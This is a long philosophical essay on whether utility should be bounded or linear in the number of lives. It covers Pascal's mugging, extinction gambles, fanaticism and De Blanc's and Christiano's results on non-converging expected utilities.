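Critics of linear utility offer a choice of that kind. In one option, humanity grows into a civilization of 10^100 people who live long and happy lives. In the other, there is a 10 percent chance of 10^102 such people and a 90 percent chance that humanity goes extinct now. With linear utility, the gamble is worth 10^101 lives, ten times as much as the sure thing. Most people would probably take the sure thing and think the gamble crazy. Neither a minuscule probability nor the suspicion that a stranger is lying can explain this preference, because the chance is one in ten and the larger population is only 100 times the smaller.

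One reply is that people can't feel the difference between the two populations, because they react to the exponents, and 102 is barely more than 100. A related reply is that moral reflection often overrules first reactions. Someone who notices that she would give the same amount to save 1,000 people as to save 10,000 concludes that her feelings don't reflect the difference in numbers, not that the other 9,000 people don't matter. The critic answers that she has good reason to correct herself there, since both numbers lie on a short, nearly straight stretch of the utility curve, but that this reason doesn't extend to 10^100. That is true, but the argument from how each person values his own life extends to any number. At least one defender of linear utility has said that he would tentatively take the gamble.

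Others keep linear utility for populations but add a penalty for extinction. If extinction has a utility of −X, the gamble is worth 10^101 − 0.9X, which is less than the sure 10^100 when X is more than 10^101. But a fixed penalty makes hardly any difference when the populations are much larger, as in a choice between 10^200 people for certain and a 10 percent chance of 10^202. A defender could instead say that no number of happy lives justifies any added risk of extinction, but then she would have to turn down a flourishing galaxy if it added even one chance in 10^50 of extinction. Or she could make the penalty proportional to the future that extinction destroys. That gives the popular answer at every scale, but it is no longer linear utility, because utility then depends partly on people who never live.

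We can also test whether extinction explains the reaction by changing what happens if the gamble fails. In the new version, humanity then carries on for billions of trillions of years with a steady ten billion people alive at a time, about 10^30 people in all. With linear utility, the gamble is still about ten times better than the sure thing. Anyone who refuses it needs a reason other than horror at extinction.

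### Refusing the mugger at any stakes

Refusing this gamble is evidence against linear utility, but not that utility is bounded. Suppose someone gives a population of 10^k people a utility of k, and extinction a utility of zero. The sure thing is worth 100 to her and the gamble only 10.2, so she refuses the gamble even though her utility has no upper limit. She would still pay Pascal's mugger if he named a large enough number.

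Suppose a man asks a woman for five dollars and promises her a prize in return, and she gives him one chance in 10^30 of being honest, however large the prize. If she maximizes expected utility and would refuse whatever he promised, then no prize can be worth more to her than 10^30 times what the five dollars are worth, so her utility is bounded. Critics of linear utility stress that having an unbounded function just means being willing to pay for some such prize, so this isn't a theory about why she refuses. Someone who says that her utility is unbounded and that she would never pay in such a case has contradicted herself.

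She can escape the contradiction by giving up one of the assumptions. She might assign lower probabilities as the stakes rise, or ignore tiny probabilities. Or she may have no utility function, because real people's choices are inconsistent. The critic can accept this last point and ask which consistent utility function would require her to change the fewest choices. He expects that function to be bounded.

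He can also point out that hardly anyone who calculates that paying the mugger has the higher expected utility accepts this as the solution. Most look for a reason not to pay. That they should refuse is evidently one of their firmest convictions, though it could be a conviction about probabilities or about being exploited.

### Where the curve flattens

A person who accepts a bound still has to decide where her utility levels off. One simple bounded function is

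u(n) = n / (n + N)

where n is the number of happy lives and N is a number she chooses. When n is much smaller than N, the function is almost linear. It reaches one half when n equals N, and it gets closer and closer to 1 as n grows. Extinction has a utility of zero. The gamble with everyone's future comes out differently for different values of N.

| | 10^100 lives for certain | 10% chance of 10^102 lives |
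|---|---|---|
| N = 10^100 | 0.5 | about 0.099 |
| N = 10^110 | about 10^-10 | about 10^-9 |

With the larger N, the gamble is ten times better than the sure thing, just as it is with linear utility. The gamble becomes the better choice once N exceeds 10^101. In general, a 10 percent chance of a population 100 times larger beats the certain population whenever N is more than ten times the certain population. So someone who thinks the gamble is crazy needs an N of 10^101 or less to justify her reaction, not just a bounded utility function. If she thinks the same kind of gamble would be just as crazy when humanity could be sure of a trillion future lives, she needs an N of 10^13 or less.

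The foundation's choice also limits N. If n is the number of lives the foundation saves, this function favors the vaccines only when N is below about 10^23. A director with an N of 10^50 would fund the project but still refuse the gamble with everyone's future.

She probably couldn't pick N without considering which populations are plausible, because nobody has an intuition that favors 10^100 over 10^110. The natural approach is to estimate how many people there could be and set N near that number, so that the function can distinguish the futures that might occur. But then her values would depend on an estimate in physics. She would be using what Cohen called a rule of regulation, and the deputy would ask what she cares about that made this N a good choice.

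The essay *Pascal's Muggle* describes how such an estimate might go wrong. A colleague at a physics institute brings the director some simple equations that exactly fit all the evidence about dark energy. The equations also imply that our descendants could use dark energy for computing, and so create about a googolplex of people, which is 10^(10^100). Suppose the director had settled on N = 10^100 before hearing this. A guaranteed population of 10^110 would then have a utility of 1 − 10^-10, so she wouldn't accept even a one-in-a-billion risk of extinction to multiply that population by ten billion.

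Whether she regrets her N depends on why she chose it. If she sincerely thought that 10^110 happy lives are nearly as good as things could get, the equations give her no reason to change her mind, and she can accept that the extra room goes unused. If she chose 10^100 because it seemed safely larger than any population that could matter, that reason no longer holds, and she would want a larger N. The treasurer could no longer tell her that the old function was wrong only about cases that never arise.

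She can't avoid the problem by choosing an enormous N. If the universe has room for only 10^60 people, an N of 10^100 makes her utility almost exactly linear over everything she could bring about. She would then give up a certain 10^58 people for a 10 percent chance of 10^60 and a 90 percent chance of extinction, which is the kind of gamble that led her to want a bound.

### Wei Dai's deal

Wei Dai's 2014 post, *Is the potential astronomical waste in our universe too small to care about?*, considers what people with different values would agree to while they are still unsure how large the universe's capacity is. "Astronomical waste" means the good lives that never happen because the universe's resources go unused. The EA Forum, a site about effective charity, lists the post in its encyclopedia-style entry *Astronomical waste*.

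In his example, Tom is a total utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible and hardly discounts the future, and Eve cares mainly about herself in the near term. Both think the universe is equally likely to support only 10^120 operations or at least 3↑↑↑3. They agree that Tom will give Eve everything he owns, $1 million, in the first case, and that Eve will give Tom $100,000 in the second. Eve accepts because she is as likely to gain $1 million as to lose $100,000. Tom accepts because he thinks $100,000 in the large universe can do incomparably more good than $1 million in the small one.

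Suppose that each dollar makes a flourishing future more likely by one in 10^15, and keep the earlier estimate of 4 × 10^93 lives for 10^120 operations. In the small universe, losing Tom's million dollars lowers the expected number of lives by 4 × 10^84. In the large universe, Eve's payment raises it by one ten-billionth of a number too large to write out. If Tom's utility is linear, he should sign. With the bounded function, he should sign only if the larger future is more than ten times as good as the smaller one, because Eve's payment is a tenth of his. That requires an N above about 4 × 10^94. If his utility levels off sooner, both futures are about equally good to him and the deal is a poor one.

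Wei Dai applied the idea to a single person who is unsure what morality requires. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord had suggested that such a person imagine a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to its probability, and do whatever the delegates would agree on. Before the evidence for a limit came in, delegates who cared about astronomical waste would have traded their votes in a small universe for extra votes in a large one. Now that the universe appears to be small, the other delegates would control the parliament, and she should stop caring much about the 10^93 lives that are still possible. Wei Dai found that he still cared about those lives, and he asked whether he should act as if the parliament had made this trade, even though it never met.

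There is a case for saying yes. If a person's moral views can't make deals with one another, she may follow a policy that is worse, according to every one of them, than another she could have followed. One objection is that ordinary learning already has a similar effect. A philanthropist who divides her money between present needs and the far future would shift some toward the present if she learned that the far future was smaller than she had hoped. But this doesn't fully replace the deal. A committed total utilitarian would shift nothing, because 10^93 lives still far outweigh every present need, whereas the deal would require her to give up nearly all her influence. Another objection is that human nature makes such deals impossible to keep. Someone who had promised to make every sacrifice for the far future if the universe proved large might burn out within a few years.

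In *Beyond Astronomical Waste* (2018), Wei Dai acknowledged that a total utilitarian might reject the argument. He also suggested looking for value outside our universe, for example by escaping from a simulation into a richer universe that runs it. He wasn't sure whether this was a form of Pascal's mugging, and he recommended only that people put themselves in a position to work out the answer. In a March 2026 comment on *Nick Bostrom how big is the cosmic endowment*, he wrote that he now often consoles himself when reading bad news that at least our universe isn't much bigger or richer.

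### Whether copies count

If the people in a vast world are mostly exact duplicates of one another, the director might value them less without valuing any kind of person less. If a computer program gave one simulated person a perfect experience, few people would see much point in filling the universe with machines that run the same program on the same input. Or suppose a rescuer can save either Alice or Bob, but not both. If the rescuer learns that an exact copy of Alice is already on her way to a distant planet, that seems to be a reason to save Bob.

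Repetition seems to matter within a life too. Nearly everyone would rather live n more ordinary years than live next year n times with their memories wiped each time, even if next year will be better than average. Simply adding up how good each year is would favor the repetition.

On the other side, a pig on a factory farm suffers in much the same way as the pig in the next stall, and this doesn't make its suffering any less urgent. Another example comes from the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which the universe keeps splitting into branches that contain versions of us. If a second occurrence of an experience added nothing, people who accept this interpretation should not mind dying in most branches as long as they survive in one, but even those who are confident of it usually mind very much.

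Counting only distinct minds limits value, because there are only so many ways a human brain can be, but the limit is extremely high. A brain has around 10^14 connections between its nerve cells. If each connection could only be strong or weak, there would still be about 10^(3 × 10^13) possible patterns. Even if only a tiny fraction of them made working minds, the 10^102 people in the gamble could all be different. The mugger could also promise enough distinct lives to make up for any probability, however small, that people normally write down. So the limit doesn't justify refusing either the gamble or the mugger's offer.

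The limit would be lower if near-duplicates also counted for less. They probably should if exact duplicates do, because a chain of people, each imperceptibly different from the next, can connect any two lives, and the discount has no sensible place to stop suddenly along it. If only ten broad features of a life mattered, with 1,000 possibilities for each, there would be 10^30 kinds of life, and the director's project could in principle save one person of each kind. Nobody knows which features matter, so this limit is as hard to place as N.

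The view also makes the value of a life depend on what exists elsewhere. In an infinite universe with galaxies throughout, everyone on Earth may have exact copies too far away for us ever to detect. If copies added no value, saving a drowning child here would add none either.

### Timid and reckless theories

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, tell a story that challenges both sides. A dying woman has a ticket from God for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for one that gives her 10 years but works only with probability 0.999. She accepts. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999 × 0.999, and each further trade multiplies the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades she holds a ticket for 10^50,000 years that has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and she dies that night.

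Each trade seemed worth making, but the result of making them all seems disastrous. Beckstead and Thomas argue that any theory for evaluating such gambles must have one of three unattractive features.

1. A timid theory sometimes says that no increase in a prize, however large, can make up for a tiny reduction in its probability.
2. A reckless theory says that for any sure prize and any positive probability, there is some finite prize so large that this probability of getting it is better than the sure thing.
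3. A non-transitive theory says that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

The proof follows the same steps as the story. If a theory is not timid, a large enough prize always makes the devil's next trade an improvement, and a finite number of trades brings the probability of winning as low as he likes. If the theory is also transitive, the last ticket is better than the first, so the theory is reckless. Someone who maximizes expected utility is reckless if their utility has no upper bound, and timid if it does.

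The bounded function makes timidity look fairly sensible in the original story. If the dying woman measures n in years and sets N at ten billion, she makes 13 trades and refuses the fourteenth. She then has a 98.7 percent chance of living ten trillion years. Her refusal is timid, since she turns down another 90 trillion years to avoid reducing her chance of survival by a tenth of a percent, but many people would be glad to be in her position.

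Other cases are harder for her. Suppose a plan has a 10 percent chance of saving 1,000 people. We change it so that, if it works, it has a 99 percent chance of saving 10,000 people and a 1 percent chance of saving 999. That seems a great improvement. We can repeat the change, each time multiplying the larger number by ten and subtracting one from the smaller. After 1,000 changes, the plan saves 10^1003 people with probability 0.099 and otherwise saves nobody. A timid theory can imply that this is no better than the original plan, and anyone who accepts that must say which of the changes did not improve the plan.

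Beckstead and Thomas also compare two gambles on a coin toss. In the first, heads brings 10^10 years of happy life and tails brings an hour of misery. In the second, heads brings 10^80 years of happy life and tails brings an hour and one second of misery. If the value of 10^10 happy years is close enough to the maximum, the extra second of misery outweighs the extra happy years. They find a limit on badness even less believable, since additional years of misery don't seem to become less bad. Any lower bound on the utility of suffering would therefore have to rest on reasons that few people find appealing.

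Reckless theories also have serious problems. Someone who prefers a tiny chance of a long enough finite life to any sure number of years must also prefer the same tiny chance of living forever, because living forever is better still. She would therefore give up any finite good for any chance, however small, of an infinite one. Her theory can also rank a gamble above every one of its possible prizes. Beckstead and Thomas suggest that our dislike of recklessness may partly reflect our inability to grasp enormous prizes, but they don't treat this as a complete defense. They also warn that an agent who handles moral uncertainty by maximizing expected utility has to be reckless herself if she gives recklessness any credence at all, as the director found when she put 1 percent confidence in the linear function.

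### Lives in distant galaxies and ancient Egypt

Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, accepts recklessness, which he calls fanaticism, because he thinks rejecting it is worse. His opening example is Dyson's Wager, which *If you accept Fanaticism, how do you respond to Pascal's wager* reproduces. A donor can give $2,000 either to a charity that distributes bednets, which will certainly prevent one death from malaria, or to researchers who study how to compute with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. There is a tiny chance that her donation, and only hers, would lead to arbitrarily many blissful lives. Expected value theory favors the research, as *Expected value theory is fanatical, but that’s a good thing* explains.

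Wilkinson lists what someone who chooses the bednets may have to accept. She must decline trades like the devil's. She must either treat pairs of gambles with the same structure differently or let absurdly small differences in probability decide her choices. An agent who uses the bounded function treats such pairs differently, because she accepts a 10 percent chance of a hundredfold increase when populations are small and rejects it when they are large. Someone who chooses the bednets must also let remote events she can't affect influence her ranking. And she will often fail to rank options the way she knows she would if she learned more. An agent who maximizes the expected value of a bounded function avoids this last problem, since an option that would be better whatever she learned also has the higher expected value now.

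The point about remote events depends on a principle that an online *Summary* of the paper calls Background Independence. Under this principle, if one gamble is at least as good as another, it remains so when we add the same fixed background to both, such as a number of happy lives in another galaxy or in the distant past. Linear utility satisfies the principle because the background adds the same amount to each gamble's expected utility and so leaves their ranking unchanged, but a bounded function of the total number of lives violates it.

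The function n/(n + N) shows how the violation happens. If b people have already lived, the gain from adding n more is proportional to n/(n + N + b), so the past population affects the agent's choices as if she had raised N by b. Suppose N is 100 billion and about 100 billion people have lived so far. She must choose between 20.05 billion future people for certain and a 10 percent chance of 100 times as many, with no future people otherwise. The gamble is better only if the certain population is less than (N + b)/10, or 20 billion, so she takes the sure thing. Then archaeologists discover that a billion more people lived in ancient Egypt than previously thought. The threshold rises to 20.1 billion, so she ought to take the gamble instead.

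Few choices are close enough for Egypt to change them, and a defender of bounded utility can say that close choices always depend on small things. Beckstead and Thomas construct a case in which the choice isn't close. The figures here are for the bounded function with an N of ten billion. There is a one in ten chance that a distant galaxy contains 10^23 happy people, and otherwise it is almost certainly empty. One plan would create 10^35 people, but it works only if the galaxy is populated. The other would create 10^23 people, but it works only if the galaxy is empty, and its overall probability of working is one in 10^13. The first plan would create a trillion times as many people with a trillion times the probability. Yet the second has about ten times the expected utility, because if the galaxy is populated, almost all the value that could ever exist already does.

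A bound is meant to keep remote possibilities from dominating an agent's choices, but the same effect lets other remote possibilities dominate them. Suppose a bounded agent is nearly certain that 10^100 happy people live elsewhere, and her N is 100 billion. A small benefit here would be worth about 10^178 times more if those people did not exist. Even if she gives that possibility only one chance in 10^100, it should determine almost everything she does. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible past. A bounded agent there might choose an act that helps a few people if the conspiracy is real over one that helps everybody if it is not.

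Wilkinson, in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, replies to Jeffrey Russell and Zachary Goodsell, who had challenged the premises of the argument for fanaticism. Russell argues that the most general form of the idea that distant events shouldn't matter counts against fanaticism, while a restricted form supports it. A fanatic therefore needs a reason for the restriction, and can't simply appeal to how odd it is to consult historians of Egypt. Barrett grants that people reason badly about small probabilities, but still defends a moderate theory on which a sure good can beat a tiny chance of a vast one. Birnbaum (2025), in *Against being fanatical*, also rejects fanaticism, starting from an account of how people construct moral theories.

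The director might try to keep her bound and ignore Egypt by counting only the lives she adds herself. But suppose 1,000 foundations with the same bounded function each count only the lives they add. Each can save a trillion people for certain or take an independent 10 percent chance of saving 100 trillion. With an N of a trillion, each chooses the certain option, and together they save 1,000 trillion people. If they had all gambled, about 100 would have won, and together they would almost certainly have saved around ten times as many people.

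## When expected utility is undefined

A director who dislikes these consequences of a bound might go back to valuing lives linearly and accept the gambles that follow. She could then be unable to rank any two grants, even two ordinary vaccination campaigns. An expected utility is a sum over outcomes, which may be undefined if there are infinitely many of them. This is the treasurer's best technical argument for letting probabilities constrain a utility function.

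### Sums that never settle

Suppose a project has infinitely many possible results, and the nth has probability 1/2^n. The table shows how much each of the first four results adds to the expected utility when utilities grow in different ways.

| Utility of the nth result | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5^n | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 3 |
| 3^n | 1.5 | 2.25 | 3.38 | 5.06 | grows without limit |
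| 2^n, alternately good and bad | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | none |

If the nth result has probability 1/2^n, utilities of 1.5^n have no upper limit, but their expected total is only 3 because the probabilities shrink faster than the utilities grow. With utilities of 3^n, each result adds more than the one before, so the total grows without limit. If the utilities are 2^n with alternating signs, starting with a positive one, the running total keeps alternating between 1 and 0. Since the results have no natural order, someone could also count two good ones for every bad one, and the total would then grow without limit.

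An infinite total is hardly more useful than having no total. If two grants both have infinite expected utility, neither has more than the other, even if one of them is changed to save 1,000 more lives for certain. The director could compare the grants result by result, so that anything her choice doesn't affect cancels out. But if some remote possibilities favor one grant and others favor its rival, the differences can form a series like the one in the last row. If she stops adding at some point, her answer depends on which remote possibility she considered last.

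### De Blanc's theorem

Such series would be a curiosity if they arose only in invented games. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved that some agents face one whenever they try something new. In his setting, an agent submits a whole number to an unknown environment, which returns another whole number, and the agent's utility depends on what comes back. He made three assumptions:

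1. The agent gives a positive probability to every rule that a computer program could follow and that fits its observations so far.
2. These probabilities don't shrink too fast. Given the program for a rule, a computer can calculate some positive number that the rule's probability never falls below. A complexity prior meets this condition.
3. Utility is unbounded, and a computer can find outcomes whose utility is as large as one likes, in the good or the bad direction.

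It follows that the expected utility of any untried input is a sum that doesn't converge.

The proof uses numbers like those in the busy beaver problem, which the mathematician Tibor Radó described in 1962. If all computer programs are listed in order, B(n) is the largest number that any of the first n programs prints before stopping. B eventually overtakes every function a computer can calculate. If some calculable function stayed above B, one could write a program that finds its own place in the list, calculates the function there and prints a larger number, which would contradict the definition of B.

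De Blanc turns each record-setting program into a hypothesis that the environment, on any untried input, runs the program and returns something whose utility is at least the number printed. The extra instructions might take 1,000 bits, which makes the hypothesis about 10^301 times less probable than the program alone, but this factor stays the same however large the printed number is. A computer can calculate a limit on how improbable these hypotheses become as one goes down the list, so B must exceed that limit infinitely often. Each time it does, probability times utility is at least 1, so infinitely many terms are at least 1 and the sum can't converge. With a bounded function, the sum always converges. De Blanc concludes that a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities exactly when it is bounded.

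Comparing two acts does not avoid the problem. These hypotheses may cancel in the comparison because they deliver their utility whatever the agent does, but a few more bits can make the reward depend on the act, and then the differences in utility also fail to converge.

In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, De Blanc (2009) extended the result to an agent that keeps acting and observing. The expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined if the agent's utility function is unbounded above, and always undefined if the function is also unbounded below. Making more observations doesn't change this, because infinitely many environments are consistent with any finite record.

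In this version, utility depends on the agent's perceptions. De Blanc called this assumption questionable, since it is like saying that people care about their perceptions of their families instead of their families. The director cares about lives, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to her. But a short program can describe a world with 3↑↑↑3 people as easily as it can describe the experience of hearing about them, so she has little reason to expect her expected utility to be defined either.

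De Blanc also considered restricting the agent to a smaller set of hypotheses. The agent would then have to give some computable environments probability zero, so it could never learn from ordinary evidence that it lived in one of them. He thought a bounded utility function might be the simplest remedy.

The theorem gives the treasurer a reason to adjust utilities in light of probabilities. But it also counts against his claim that a utility function can be harmlessly wrong about situations nobody will face, because here the values of such situations prevent an agent from making ordinary choices.

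### Gambles with infinitely many outcomes

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't reveal this problem because it covers only gambles with finitely many outcomes. In *VNM agents and lotteries involving an infinite number of possible outcomes*, Alex Mennen shows how to construct an agent that meets all the theorem's conditions, gives every single outcome a utility of 0, and gives one gamble with infinitely many of those outcomes a utility of 1. This peculiar result is possible because none of the conditions connects the value of an infinite gamble to the values of its outcomes. Mennen suggests also requiring a rational agent to maximize expected utility for infinite gambles. Such an agent must have a bounded utility function, since otherwise some infinite gambles would have no expected utility.

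Savage's theory includes infinite gambles from the start. His seventh axiom, P7, requires that if someone likes an act at least as much as every outcome another act could give, she likes it at least as much as the other act. Likewise, if she likes an act no more than any of those outcomes, she must like it no more than the other act. P7 and Savage's other axioms together imply that utility is bounded.

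If utility has no limit, there is a St. Petersburg game with prizes worth at least 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the person prefers playing it to any single outcome. For example, a version that pays only for the first 2,000 flips is better than an outcome worth 1,000, and the full game is at least as good as that version. Replacing the smallest prize with a better one must improve the game, because the new game is better half the time and otherwise the same. But each prize in the improved game is a single outcome, so the person prefers the original game to every one of them. By P7, the original is then at least as good as the improved game. The axioms therefore contradict each other unless utility has a limit.

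Savage did not notice at first that his axioms imply bounded utility. Peter Fishburn published a proof in 1970. Without axiom P7, the other axioms allow unbounded utility, but they no longer guarantee that a person ranks gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes by expected utility.

The online essay *Utility need not be bounded* accepts the proof but disputes its axioms. It compares expected utility to the area under a curve. Some curves, such as an endless sine wave, have no total area. Mathematicians conclude that the idea of area has limits, not that numbers must be bounded. The essay likewise revises Savage's axioms to allow unbounded utility. In the revised theory, the St. Petersburg game has infinite value and a restricted status. The theory doesn't cover games whose payoffs alternate in sign.

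Kenneth Arrow's theorem shows that no voting system can meet a few reasonable conditions. One reader compared this approach to claiming to have overcome that theorem by leaving out the elections that cause trouble. The reader gave the excluded games some probability and had preferences about them. The author replied that his axioms exclude less than Savage's do, since they still allow everything Savage's allow. That is true, but it doesn't help an agent who thinks she might be in one of the excluded situations.

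Jeffrey and Bolker's theory already permits unbounded desirabilities, as long as every proposition has a finite one. An agent in that theory has only the prospects that her picture of the world contains, so she can't make up gambles at will, and her probabilities must give each prospect a finite average desirability. So although a proposition's own improbability doesn't lower its desirability, the desirabilities taken together still have to fit her probabilities.

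### A gamble that is better than itself

The trouble arises even without numerical utilities. In *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* (2022), Paul Christiano derives a contradiction from assumptions about preferences alone. He assumes that there is an endless sequence of outcomes, each more than twice as good as the last. He also assumes that replacing every part of a gamble with something better improves the gamble, which he calls Dominance, and that no gamble is better than itself.

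Suppose a project could save 0, 1, 3, 9, 27 or more lives, with the number tripling at each step after 1. The director replaces every result with a coin toss between saving nobody and saving the next number up.

| Lives saved | Chance | Replacement: a coin toss between |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 and 1 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 0 and 3 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 0 and 9 |
| 9 | 1/16 | 0 and 27 |

Every replacement is an improvement if she values lives linearly. For example, an even chance of saving three people is better than saving one for certain. But after all the replacements, the chance of saving nobody is 1/2, the chance of saving one person is half of 1/2, or 1/4, and the chance of saving three is half of 1/4, or 1/8. These are the original chances, so improving every outcome has left her with the same project.

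The problem is worse if there is also no limit to how bad the results can be. Suppose the possible results are worth 1, −3, 9, −27 and so on, with chances of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. Their contributions to the expected utility are then 0.5, −0.75, 1.125, −1.6875 and so on. If we pair the first result with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, every pair is bad, so the gamble seems worse than nothing. But if we leave the first result on its own and pair the second with the third, the fourth with the fifth, and so on, the first result and every pair are good, so the same gamble seems better than nothing. To avoid this contradiction, one must deny that a mixture of bad gambles is bad or that a mixture of good gambles is good.

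Christiano thinks the easiest way out is to give up unbounded utility, but he notes that whether someone's utility is unbounded is a fact about her preferences, which she may be unable to change. She could refuse to compare infinitely good prospects, but then she wouldn't care about receiving an extra dollar in every possible world, or about doubling the probability of all the good worlds. Ignoring small probabilities conflicts with Dominance even for finite gambles, because combining several gambles can push an outcome's probability below the threshold. Using more exotic numbers, including infinite ones, doesn't help, because the argument doesn't depend on utilities being ordinary numbers.

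She could also insist that every gamble has only finitely many outcomes. Christiano replies that if a child may someday face any of infinitely many decisions, the child's parents already face infinitely many possible outcomes when they choose how to raise the child. He suspects that someone determined to keep unbounded utility should stop representing uncertainty with probabilities. He later became more sympathetic to giving up Dominance, although he still found it jarring.

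### What it costs to keep the preferences

*Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs, 2020) shows how unbounded preferences can lead someone into a certain loss. Lin values money linearly and has a ticket for a St. Petersburg game. A stranger offers to trade it for a ticket to another such game, played with a different coin, and to add $100. The trip to make the trade costs $50, less than the $100 she would gain, so she goes. When she arrives, she learns that the stranger's ticket has won $16. Her own game is still unresolved, and she values it above any finite sum, so she turns down the $116 and goes home. She would have done the same whatever the stranger's ticket had won, so following her preferences at each step was certain to leave her $50 worse off than if she had stayed at home.

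Lin violates what Russell and Isaacs call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. According to this principle, if a person would prefer one option to another whatever the answer to some question, she should prefer it before she learns the answer, even if there are infinitely many possible answers. Lin would prefer her own ticket if she learned the stranger's result, whatever it was, and would prefer the stranger's ticket if she learned her own result, whatever it was. To follow the principle, she would have to prefer each ticket to the other, which is impossible.

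Savage's sure-thing principle is the version for questions with finitely many answers. Russell and Isaacs argue that the usual reasons for it apply equally to the infinite version. People who violate either one can choose plans that are sure to do worse than an available alternative, pay to avoid information, and reject the advice of a friend who shares their values and knows more. Questions with infinitely many answers aren't unusual, since nobody could list everything she might see out of a window. A decision theorist who rejects the infinite version therefore risks undermining the case for ordinary expected utility theory.

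The principle doesn't quite require bounded utility. Suppose Maggie can go to an aquarium, go to a park or stay at home, and she prefers any chance of the aquarium, however small, to the certainty of the park. No ordinary utility function represents her preferences, but she never runs into Lin's problem. Russell and Isaacs prove that the principle excludes an endless sequence of prospects each at least twice as good as the last, so it still excludes utility that is linear in lives.

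Russell and Isaacs also present the case on the other side. Vann McGee argued that if utility is bounded, there must be some future date such that a person should give up a thousand years of bliss starting then for a Snickers bar today. Methuselah, another example, would trade a dollar for any chance of a longer life, however small, if the extension were long enough. They find his preferences perfectly sensible, even though these lead to the same trouble as Lin's, and admit that they are not sure what to think.

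### Gambles that no evidence could support

A reader of Christiano's essay argued that unbounded utility is harmless if extremely good and bad events are unlikely enough. The agent then never has to evaluate the gambles that cause the contradictions, because no evidence could convince her that she faced one.

For example, suppose she gives the nth result a prior probability of 2/3^n and a utility of 2^n. Her expected utility is 4. For her to face a St. Petersburg game, evidence would have to change the probabilities to 1/2^n. It would have to multiply the hundredth result's probability by about 2 × 10^17, and later results' by even more. But evidence that had a one in a million chance of appearing can't make any hypothesis more than a million times as probable as before, so her expected utility after seeing it is at most 4 million. Her expected utility will stay finite however long she keeps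 learning.

This answers the charge that unbounded utility must lead to undefined sums. It doesn't help an agent with a complexity prior and linear utility, whose sums don't converge even before she has seen any evidence. Christiano thought his own beliefs were like that, at least about the expected number of happy people. He also objected that an agent who excludes these gambles has no preferences about them, even in a thought experiment. The deputy would agree, since she wants to ask how much one would care about situations that will never arise.

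Mennen's example also raises the question of why the sums must converge for infinite gambles that evidence could support, if von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions don't require the agent to rank those by expected utility either. She might say that slight changes in probability shouldn't abruptly change a gamble's value, so an infinite gamble should be worth about as much as the finite gambles closest to it. But if this idea applies to all gambles, it is enough on its own to require bounded utility. If utility is linear in the number of people saved, a 1/N chance of saving N people is as good as saving one for certain. As N grows, the gamble gets closer to certainly saving nobody, but its value stays the same. To keep utility unbounded, she would need a reason to apply the idea only to some gambles.

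She might complain instead that Mennen's agent is irrational because it values a gamble above every one of its possible results. That complaint is fair, but she would need another theorem to show that avoiding this fault commits her to expected utility for the gambles she can actually face.

### Fitting utilities to a prior

If convergence depends on both utilities and probabilities, an agent could choose an unbounded utility function to suit her prior. De Blanc gives an example in which the utility of a sequence of perceptions is the length of the shortest program that produces it. No computer can calculate this function in general, so his theorem doesn't apply to it. He states that its expected value is finite.

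That holds for the prior he uses as an illustration, in which the probability halves from each program to the next in a numbered list, but not for a complexity prior, in which it halves only with each extra bit. Up to a constant factor, all the numbers with k binary digits together have a probability of at least 1/k². Most of them take about k bits to describe, so together they add at least about 1/k to the sum, and 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. In any case, nobody cares about outcomes in proportion to how hard they are to describe.

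In an example closer to the director's own concerns, suppose her prior gives a probability of 1/2^k to a future with 10^k lives, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. With linear utility, these futures contribute 5, 25, 125 and so on to her expected utility, and the sum grows without limit. She could instead give 10^k lives a utility of 1.5^k. Her expected utility is then 3, as in the first row of the earlier table, and there is still no limit to how good things can be. With this function, 10^30 lives are about 438 times as good as 10^15.

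Then she discovers that she overlooked a family of physical theories, and that the probability of 10^k lives should have been 0.8^k/4. The contributions are now 0.3, 0.36, 0.43 and so on, and their sum has no limit. She could make the sum converge again by changing her utilities to 1.1^k, but then 10^30 lives would be only about four times as good as 10^15. She has learned nothing about how those people's lives would go or what she owes them. Yet if the deputy asks her to choose between saving 10^15 people for certain and saving 10^30 with a stated probability, her new utilities change her answer, even though the probabilities she corrected are irrelevant to that choice.

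If she keeps the old utilities, she can't compare her options. No ordinary evidence could have moved her from the old probabilities to the new ones, for the reason given above, but finding an error in her reasoning could. She doesn't even have to be convinced that she made an error, because any chance above zero that the corrected prior is right makes her expected utility infinite, as with the bank that might have unlimited money. To keep using the fitted function, she must be certain that her prior makes enormous populations improbable enough for her expected utility to be finite.

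If a utility function grows more slowly, its expected utility can stay finite despite larger mistakes in the prior. If 10^k lives have a utility of k, the expected utility under the corrected prior is only 5. But only a bounded function has a finite expected utility under every prior, because for any unbounded function there is some prior under which the sum diverges. The treasurer can take this as an argument for a bound that doesn't depend on getting the probabilities right.

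### A bound too high to affect the grant

The treasurer can't use convergence to defend his cap of 10^15 lives. Suppose the director's utility is linear up to 3↑↑↑↑3 lives, saved or lost, and flat beyond that. Every expected utility is then finite, and she meets all the conditions in Savage's and Christiano's arguments. On the figures she was given, she would still fund the project that might save 10^30 people and pay a mugger who threatened 3↑↑↑3 lives. To justify a cap low enough to change those decisions, he needs evidence about how much people care, which convergence doesn't provide.

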